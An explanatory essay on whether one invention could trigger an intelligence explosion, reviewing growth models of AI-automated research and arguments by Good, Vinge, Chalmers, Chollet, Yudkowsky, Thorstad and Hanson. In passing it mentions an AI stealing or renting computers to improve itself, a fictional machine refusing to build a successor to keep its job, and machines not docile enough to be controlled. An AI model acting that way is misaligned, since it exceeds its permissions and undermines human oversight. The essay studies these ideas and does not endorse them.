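# Whether a single technological breakthrough can trigger an intelligence explosion

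## What it means for one invention to set off an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. This happens through a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and those help build still better ones, with or without human involvement. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design machines cleverer than itself.

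A weak form of the loop already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The group judges that the gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though newer systems are probably getting close. Researchers disagree about what would strengthen the loop enough to cause an explosion. One old and popular answer is a single invention. The many proposed candidates include a program that can rewrite itself, a deep insight into how intelligence works, much faster computers, machines that build objects atom by atom, and a working copy of a human brain in software.

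### Three claims about what causes what

People in this debate tend to mix up three claims. The boldest is that AI progress depends on human researchers until one invention starts a loop in which progress feeds itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined a modern version of this claim in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They imagine a system that can do all of AI research and development by itself, from choosing the research question to testing the finished model. They set out to check whether building such a system would cross a threshold and start a runaway loop.

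A more modest claim is that the loop strengthens gradually, through many advances. There would still be a date when it became strong enough to sustain itself, but no single advance would have caused it. Older technologies give this view some support. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips run better chip-design tools, which help engineers design better chips. That loop has run for decades without an explosion. They suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over, since each improvement in software then speeds up a growing share of the research that leads to the next one.

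The remaining claim is that the great inventions of the future will be products of the loop, not its cause. Chan and colleagues list medical cures and large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing among the things an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. An invention can be both a product and a cause if AI systems help to make it and it then strengthens the loop. The dispute in such a case is over how strong the loop was before the invention.

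A trigger of an intelligence explosion is an invention after which the acceleration of AI progress sustains itself, and without which, other things equal, it would not yet do so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. A company that doubles its staff and data centres every year will probably improve its models faster, but this is not an intelligence explosion, because the acceleration depends on growing outside inputs.

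An invention can be a precondition for an intelligence explosion without setting one off. A woodpile must be dry before a match can light it, and drying may take all summer, but dry wood can sit for years without burning. Similarly, every modern AI system needs the transistor, yet more than seventy years have passed since its invention without an intelligence explosion.

The last of many necessary steps is harder to distinguish from a trigger. A large stack of damp hay heats up as it ferments and can grow hot enough to catch fire without a match. Some final fraction of a degree takes it past the ignition point, and without that fraction the hay would have burned a day later. That fraction meets the definition of a trigger, even though it contributed no more than any earlier rise of the same size. It therefore also helps to ask how much of the necessary progress a proposed trigger contributed,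 and how soon something else would have contributed the same.

### Why a great leap may start nothing

The difference between a leap and a loop can be defined mathematically. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute (computing power) needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. If a new training method halves the compute needed to match last year's model, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, which means A grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

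The standard way to model feedback of this kind is an equation in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is the rate at which A increases, k is a constant, and p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly that rate depends on the current level of A. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from the same equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but writes r for the exponent. Several of the economic papers use r for a different quantity, which comes up below.

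Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(p−1). If p is below 1, that rate falls as A rises, so efficiency keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally. The real process would diverge from the curve before then, but the model would still have been useful if it fitted a long stretch of the growth.

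If a discovery raises A tenfold overnight, the growth rate changes by a factor of 10^(p−1). It therefore rises if the exponent p is greater than 1, stays the same if p equals 1, and falls if p is less than 1.

| Growth exponent p | Growth rate just after a tenfold jump | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 32% of its former value | progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | unchanged | steady exponential growth, from a higher level |
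| 1.5 | about 3.2 times its former value | an acceleration already under way arrives sooner |

In the top row, the field slows down after the breakthrough. The speed of progress in this model depends only on the level of A, so the jump moves the field along a curve it was going to follow anyway, and at p = 0.5 progress slows further along that curve. If efficiency had been tripling every year, a tenfold jump would be worth about two years of ordinary progress. It would also use up two years of ideas, so researchers would immediately face the problems they would otherwise have met two years later.

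With p = 1.5 the jump has a larger effect. If A again starts at a rate that would triple it in a year, the equation reaches infinity in about 1.8 years without the jump, but in only seven months after it. The acceleration was already sustaining itself before the discovery, so the discovery brings the explosion forward but does not trigger it. An invention that only raises the level of A does not trigger an explosion in any of the three cases. To do that, it has to change the exponent or do something equivalent.

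### How AI labour changes the exponent

The exponent has a natural interpretation in the economics of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which technology grows according to

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ a constant for their productivity. The Greek letters λ and β describe two ways in which research disappoints. Extra researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, so λ is usually below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the staff raises the pace by about 52%. And ideas get harder to find, because each can be found only once and people tend to find the easy ones first, which is the effect that β measures. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already spent, such as removing duplicated text from training data that developers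 had scraped from the web.

If the number of human researchers is fixed, L is constant and the exponent p equals 1 − β. Since β is positive, p stays below 1 and growth slows. People have avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers as ideas got harder to find.

AI labour could take the place of the hiring. Suppose AI systems can do the researchers' work, and they run on a fixed stock of compute, C. The amount of research labour is then C × A, because doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. (The algebra takes one measure of efficiency to cover both training a model and running it.) Put C × A in place of L and the equation becomes

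dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent p has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, for illustration, p is 0.5 with human researchers and 1.1 with AI researchers. Ideas are still as hard to find, and researchers still duplicate each other's work as much. The only change is that better software now adds to the workforce that improves the software, and this is enough to raise p above 1.

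Economists often state the same condition in terms of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is 1.2 in this example. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of input then more than doubles efficiency, and slows if r is below 1. The exponent 1 + λ − β exceeds 1 exactly when r does. According to Tadepalli, published central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4, so the evidence does not settle whether r is above 1.

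So the mathematics does allow a trigger, which would be something that lets AI labour replace human labour in AI research. With an exponent of 1.1, though, the explosion would be gentle. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 7% less time than the one before, and a tenfold jump in A would raise the growth rate by only a quarter. Ord also points out that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes only a growing number of equally able researchers, which he calls a "labour explosion". He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

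The algebra doesn't require the replacement to happen in one step, which supports the gradual view. Let a be the weight of AI labour in research, so that 1% more AI labour adds a% to total research effort. In the simplest version of the model, the exponent p is 1 − β + aλ. With the same illustrative values, p passes 1 when a passes about 0.83. Suppose ten inventions each raise a by 0.1, starting from zero. After the eighth, p is 0.98, and after the ninth it is 1.04. The ninth invention takes the field over the threshold, although it raises a by no more than each of the others. A single system that raised a from 0.1 to 1 would clearly count as a trigger.

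Tadepalli gives a more careful treatment, which makes it harder for a single invention to set off an explosion. The usual equation lets a larger number of researchers make up for lower ability, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute delivers on those tasks. With compute and human staff held fixed, acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more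 tasks without adding any labour.

In that model, AI never automates all research tasks, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to humans shrinks quickly enough. The condition therefore depends on the speed of two trends and doesn't require a moment when research becomes "automated". An invention that let AI do many new tasks at once would be another one-off jump unless the trend also changed.

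### A burst of speed is not yet a loop

Automated researchers would raise the exponent and would also make the workforce much larger on the first day. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model that initial speed-up separately from the returns that determine what happens next. The speed-up could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. At λ = 0.6, a workforce a thousand times larger would work about 63 times as fast.

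Suppose that this happens but that ideas get harder to find more quickly than in the earlier example, with β = 0.8. Then r is 0.75 and the acceleration cannot sustain itself. If efficiency had been tripling every year beforehand, the equation gives about twelve years' worth of progress at the old pace in the first year after automation, three in the second and fewer than two in the third. These figures are much too high because they ignore every other obstacle, but they show that a process can compress years of progress into months and then slow down. The first year would count as an intelligence explosion by the definition of Chan and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. By that standard the first year would fall far short, and the system that caused the burst of progress would not be a trigger.

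The equation leaves out obstacles that could matter a good deal. Researchers need data, and they need compute both for experiments and for running automated researchers. Some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time, and a single training run can take three months or more. Any of these could become a bottleneck, limiting overall progress because AI does not speed it up.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck can turn apparent take-off into what they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that initially use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can make training more than twice as efficient. A low ceiling has the same effect. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already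 use half of its capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Progress during such a spurt might pass every test for a self-sustaining loop, since the exponent would be above 1 for a time. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation with public data that the loop as a whole is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

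The equations so far treat feedback as smooth, as if each improvement fed back instantly, but real feedback loops proceed in steps. Ord uses the example of the howl from a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, the speaker plays it louder, and the louder sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. If they were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps lasting about a tenth of a second each. Steps that short sound like a continuous rise, and a smooth equation describes the rise well.

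Each step, or trip around the feedback loop, takes far longer in AI research. Ord calls this duration the generation time. A model can redesign its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better method of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

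If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of steps can take place before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains per step. For example, gains that grow with the square of A lead to a singularity in the smooth equation, but with steps of fixed length they lead only to growth far faster than exponential. A singularity requires the steps to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Steps of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year, so infinitely many of them fit inside it. Steps of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date.

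Under Ord's theorem, growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the total gain is unlimited. Even a loop with rapidly growing gains never does so if its generation times shrink slightly too slowly. Dwindling gains can be enough if the times shrink slightly faster, as long as the gains still add up without limit. Earlier models by Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had shrinking generation times built in, because their machines sped up their own designers with each generation.

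Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, because making and testing an improvement takes some minimum time, whether a human or a machine does it. If generation time has a minimum and each generation brings the same percentage gain, growth eventually becomes exponential, though it can still be very fast. Improving efficiency by 20% every four months multiplies it by about 1.7 a year. The same gain every month multiplies it by nearly 9, and every week by about 13,000. An invention that cut the generation time from four months to one would therefore raise the growth rate permanently, but the rate would not keep rising afterwards.

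From this follows the course that Ord finds plausible for an intelligence explosion, which he divides into phases numbered from zero:

- Phase 0: human researchers drive progress, and growth is exponential at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate climbs throughout, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Phase 2: the generation time reaches its floor. Fully automated research continues at a steady and much faster exponential rate.
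- Phase 3: capability nears some ceiling, whether in the hardware, the algorithms, the data or intelligence itself, and the curve flattens out.

The acceleration happens in phase 1. In this account, increasing amounts of AI research produce it, and no single event starts it. That is an expectation about how automation will proceed, and the theorem does not depend on it. A sudden invention could make phase 1 very short. Ord adds that the absence of a singularity does not make the result safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

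His results also make a trigger difficult to recognise when it happens. Whether growth runs to infinity depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Suppose monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% after a celebrated invention. In the simple power-law equation, a rising growth rate must end in a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten points a month forever, the level would still be finite at every date, and three months of figures could not show whether the rate would keep rising at all.

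## The first ultraintelligent machine in Good, Vinge and Chalmers

The oldest proposed trigger is a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work, including designing machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed before. He expected giant strides every month on problems such as those of medicine, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Later writers quote his 1965 version of the idea.

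### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of the argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
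2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The fourth step does not follow from the third alone, because a machine that designs better machines than people can might still be unable to improve on itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why it can. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than that one, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

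Good concluded that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The proviso limits only the claim about the last invention, since a machine that ignored human wishes could still design a better one, though people might then need further inventions to deal with it. Good also considered a machine, taken from a science-fiction story, that refused to design a successor because it didn't want to lose its job. He answered that it could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

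In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he also assumed it was fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the cost. He had described the route in more detail in 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby for many times the expense, and match the baby Newton or do better for a small percentage more.

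Good thought the last step to an ultraintelligent machine would be easy because a machine would not face two possible limits on human brains. He suggested that the risk of making people top-heavy might limit the size of their heads, and that neurons might already be as small as they could be without too much noise in their signals. He also mentioned that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, but he thought the facts that seemed to support this had better explanations.

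### What Good expected to come first

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to come at the end of a long programme of research. He thought designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he spent most of the 1965 paper on a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings. He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and correction, much as a child does. Its designers would have to find the right settings gradually, through speculation, theory and experiment.

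Good also thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need a new kind of hardware, which he called "ultraparallel". He expected computers to send pulses about a million times as fast as neurons do, but he estimated that the human cortex had about five billion neurons, working in parallel far more than any computer did. He suggested linking the machine's artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters tuned to one another. He was not certain that the machine had to be ultraparallel, because the brain might need so many neurons only to make up for their unreliability.

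At $10 per artificial neuron, simulating a human nervous system would cost about $100 billion, and Good doubted that anyone would pay much towards an ultraintelligent machine before seeing one. In the meantime, he expected people and computers working closely together to perform the best intellectual feats, and he thought these feats would attract large grants for further work by about 1980. He wrote that nobody would start designing the machine until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

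So the machine that Good called an invention depends on a theory of the brain, parallel hardware, a long series of smaller machines and the money they bring in. It could still be the trigger if the earlier machines contributed little to the design of later ones. If, as Good guessed, ultraintelligence costs only twice as much as human-level intelligence, it will follow soon afterwards, and weaker machines will have little time to speed up research. If the gap between the two is wide, machines that fall short of ultraintelligence will have worked on their successors for years. The loop of machines designing better machines would then have strengthened gradually, and might have become self-sustaining before any machine met Good's definition.

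Under that definition, a machine that designed computers better than anyone alive but wrote poor poetry would not count as ultraintelligent, though it would have all the abilities that Good's argument requires.

### Von Neumann's acceleration and Vinge's cause

The mathematician John von Neumann had foreseen something similar that did not depend on a special machine. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. On this view, the acceleration is a property of technology as a whole and is not caused by any single invention.

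Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, made the term "singularity" widely known. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Ulam's recollection and comments that von Neumann appears to have had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the singularity had a "precise cause", the creation of beings with greater-than-human intelligence. Without them he expected only a glut of new technology that people would never properly absorb. He argued from a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, because new designs have to be tried out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Greater intelligence would speed up this testing again, and it could also create still more intelligent beings in even less time.

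Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network "wakes up" together with its users.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. From that trend Vinge predicted that the event would come within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Having several routes also makes it less likely that any one invention is indispensable, since a failure on one would leave the others open. Vinge thought the routes through networks and interfaces were probably much easier than pure AI. He said that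 progress on them was already under way, and that in most cases the people responsible didn't recognise it for what it was.

In Vinge's account, the final step looks more like a small adjustment than a great invention. He expected many false starts with the software, so machines would not become self-aware until well after hardware had surpassed the brain. He thought the "precipitating event" would probably surprise even the people responsible, and he imagined one of them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Elsewhere in the essay he compared the singularity to an avalanche, since a small nudge can set off even a large one. He meant that people had some freedom to choose how the singularity began, though it might be hard to tell which nudge was right.

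In Vinge's account, years of hardware improvement and failed software create the conditions for an intelligence explosion. The change of parameters would trigger it only as the last small step in that build-up, and another laboratory could soon make a similar change.

Vinge also described a world in which the singularity never happens. In August 1992 the company Thinking Machines held a workshop on building a machine that thinks, where participants disagreed about how much computing the brain does. Most thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons are far more powerful than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been as much as ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design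 work needed for further progress. There would be some very powerful computers and perhaps a golden age, but no runaway growth in intelligence.

For the singularity to happen, hardware has to keep improving until it can support superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought this would require machines to take over more of the design work along the way. A weak form of the feedback loop would therefore have to be running before the superhuman intelligence supposed to cause the singularity existed.

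### Two premises that Good left unstated

Chalmers set out the argument more carefully, using three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He deliberately left the timing loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

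Each claim has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely defeater. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might see no advantage in creating their own successors.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people have no easy way to make it produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning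 algorithm or run it for longer. Good's guess that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as human-level AI assumes that the method is extendible. If it isn't, a machine could match people at every task without leading to AI+.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that any increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design other intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first, which Chalmers suggests as one possible threshold for superintelligence. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good's reasoning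 requires, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

Even with proportionality, the speed of the process depends on how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take 147 years at three years each, but about four years at one month each. Chalmers therefore adds a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

These percentages assume a scale for measuring intelligence, and the answer depends on which scale is used. If one measure grows by 10% every generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the logarithm's percentage growth shrinks. Chalmers accepts that for almost any measure on which his argument works, there is another on which it fails. He requires only a measure that fits ordinary judgements about who or what is more intelligent.

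Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require general intelligence. It needs an ability that helps a system create others with more of that ability, and programming might be one. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would also improve if they were closely enough connected to it. A system below human level could start the process if it could design a better version of itself, although Chalmers isn't sure that such systems are possible. This makes the trigger easier to build than Good's machine, and an intelligence explosion could begin before any machine surpasses people at everything.

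### Chollet's objection that no mind improves alone

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, argued against the idea in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the idea, answered the essay passage by passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argues that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human.

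Yudkowsky replied with an example about coins. Suppose someone has seen a coin of unknown bias land heads M times and tails N times. A rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 probability of heads on the next toss. A rule that always answers 73% does better if the coin's true bias is 73%, but Laplace's rule gets close to the right answer within a couple of hundred tosses, and it does equally well with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, since she can notice a repeating pattern of one head and two tails. The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible sequence, including all those in which a thousand heads in a row are no guide to the next toss. The real world has regularities, so some methods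 can be better than others across a very wide range of problems. This answers the objection based on the theorem, but it doesn't show how quickly a more general mind could improve AI.

Chollet also argued that if brains determined how well people solve problems, those with exceptional IQs would take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered that human brains all share one basic design and differ only slightly. He argued that the limits of the cleverest humans are poor evidence about machines, just as the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets was no evidence that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

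A stronger objection comes from Chollet, who argues that no individual can build an AI greater than himself. He expects civilisation to do it, with its books, computers and many generations of researchers, and a superhuman AI would be one more contributor. This exposes a gap in Good's argument, because Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", but no single person would have built it. A machine could surpass each of a thousand engineers and still achieve less than all of them working together with the tools and knowledge they had inherited. To improve on itself, it has to outperform the whole effort that produced it.

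Yudkowsky's best answer is that one system sometimes outperforms a civilisation. People had built up knowledge of Go over generations, but AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play far better than any human in three days, without using human games. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Human groups often combine their abilities badly because speech is slow. These cases refute the claim that no single system can far surpass what a civilisation has achieved. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, while a new training method needs expensive experiments and can take months to assess. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero's progress involved nothing like a machine redesigning itself.

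Chollet's last objection is that self-improving loops are common, but bottlenecks keep their progress linear or make it level off. For example, better robots build better robots, and science produces tools for more science. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops run at very different speeds, as the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon shows. He also pointed to world economic output, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around the bottlenecks. This example refutes Chollet's claim that loops cannot produce exponential growth. But the number of workers and researchers grew over the same period, so it doesn't show that a loop can keep accelerating when its outside inputs aren't growing.

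Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would limit the gains from faster thinking. He suggested that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, the field might progress only fifty times as fast. He gave no calculation for this figure, but even a much smaller speed-up would compress years of research into months.

### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would then make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks it needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often fades. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become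 infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's most general reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In the semiconductor industry, each unit of research effort produced about one eighteenth as much progress in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that AI researchers would face the same trouble, because the difficulty lies in the problems and would remain whoever worked on them.

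Thorstad is right about the problems, but the equation for automated research already allows for them, and growth still accelerates under it if better software adds enough AI labour to outweigh them. He acknowledges that several models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity. His examples therefore make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Chalmers accepts that physical limits exist but sees little reason to think human minds are close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the best possible design. An intelligence explosion in the broad sense does not have to continue forever, so Thorstad's point is much stronger against the infinite growth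 that some models predict.

Another objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, a pattern Thorstad reports in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Chalmers's warning about scales is a partial reply. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in the rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Neither ratings nor odds show how much better a system has become at designing AI, which is what matters here.

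Thorstad's criticism of the proportionality thesis is harder to answer. Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, but that this small difference allowed him to design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern would continue through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but less able to design computers, so the example doesn't link intelligence to design ability. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything.

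Chalmers anticipated part of this. He argues that the thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He adds that if the gains did diminish, a modest increase in intelligence together with a large increase in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. Even the narrower thesis needs evidence that gains in design ability would persist for dozens of generations, and the Turing example does not provide it.

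### What kind of invention the machine is

Good's argument proves that if people build a machine that is better at designing machines than the whole effort that produced it, and it has similar resources, then a still better machine is possible. It doesn't follow that the improvements will continue for long or come quickly. Good also needed an extendible method, gains that don't shrink, and short times between generations, and he argued for none of these beyond his guess about the cost.

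The argument also barely covers how the first machine would come about. "Ultraintelligent machine" describes a level of performance, as "aircraft that can cross the Atlantic" does. The first aircraft to cross nonstop, in 1919, was a modified bomber with extra fuel tanks, and its range depended on many earlier improvements in engines and wings. A machine could pass Good's threshold in the same way, with no great discovery just before it. A single breakthrough would be responsible for the machine only if it took AI most of the way from well below the threshold to well above it.

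## One insight into intelligence and the Yudkowsky–Hanson dispute

One candidate for such a breakthrough is an insight into how general intelligence works. In this scenario, a small team finds it and builds a seed AI, a program that understands its own design well enough to begin improving it without human help. Each improvement makes the program better at finding the next one, and within months, or even hours, it is far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky argued for years that something like this was likely, while the economist Robin Hanson thought it very unlikely. They debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, and they called the event "foom".

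Hanson agreed that AI could transform the economy. In 1998 he had predicted that world output would eventually take between a month and a year to double. But he expected the whole economy to produce this acceleration, and couldn't see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could outrun all the others.

### Why a seed AI might run away

Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use the gains to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to get more and faster computers and to improve its own algorithms. For this reason Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. He argued that the outcome depends on what he called the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking an AI gets from the thinking it puts into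 improving itself.

The speed of reinvestment can matter more than the size of each gain. Yudkowsky compared an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1% an hour. The second grows about 6,300-fold in a year because its gains compound every hour. An AI choosing between investments would therefore start by rewriting its code, or by renting or stealing computers, and build chip factories later.

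Yudkowsky put the argument into equations during the debate, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). In his model, when a steady outside force improves a mind, as evolution did with brains, the mind's ability grows roughly linearly, y = m × t. When the mind's own ability drives the improvement, the equation becomes dy/dt = m × y, and growth is exponential. He thought real self-improvement would either peter out quickly or take off, because anything in between would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

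That division is too sharp. The second equation is the case where the growth exponent p equals 1. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, but ability still grows without limit, as the square of time. Just above 1, as in the earlier example with p = 1.1, each doubling is only slightly faster than the last. An AI with an exponent anywhere near 1 could therefore improve at a moderate pace through many doublings. In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky defended his view by arguing that the speeds people would experience as gradual are a small part of all possible speeds, much as liveable temperatures are rare in the universe. A reader replied that people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, so the process would at least begin at a human pace. This seems right to me about the start, but it is weak evidence about the later stages.

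Yudkowsky thought an AI could start an intelligence explosion without being as capable as Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection produced the human brain without understanding anything, by trying roughly 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. An AI much less clever than a computer scientist might do the same if it searched more efficiently than evolution and tried far more designs than people can. His best guess was that the starting point lay between an improved version of the software tools of his day and many fast copies of John von Neumann working on AI.

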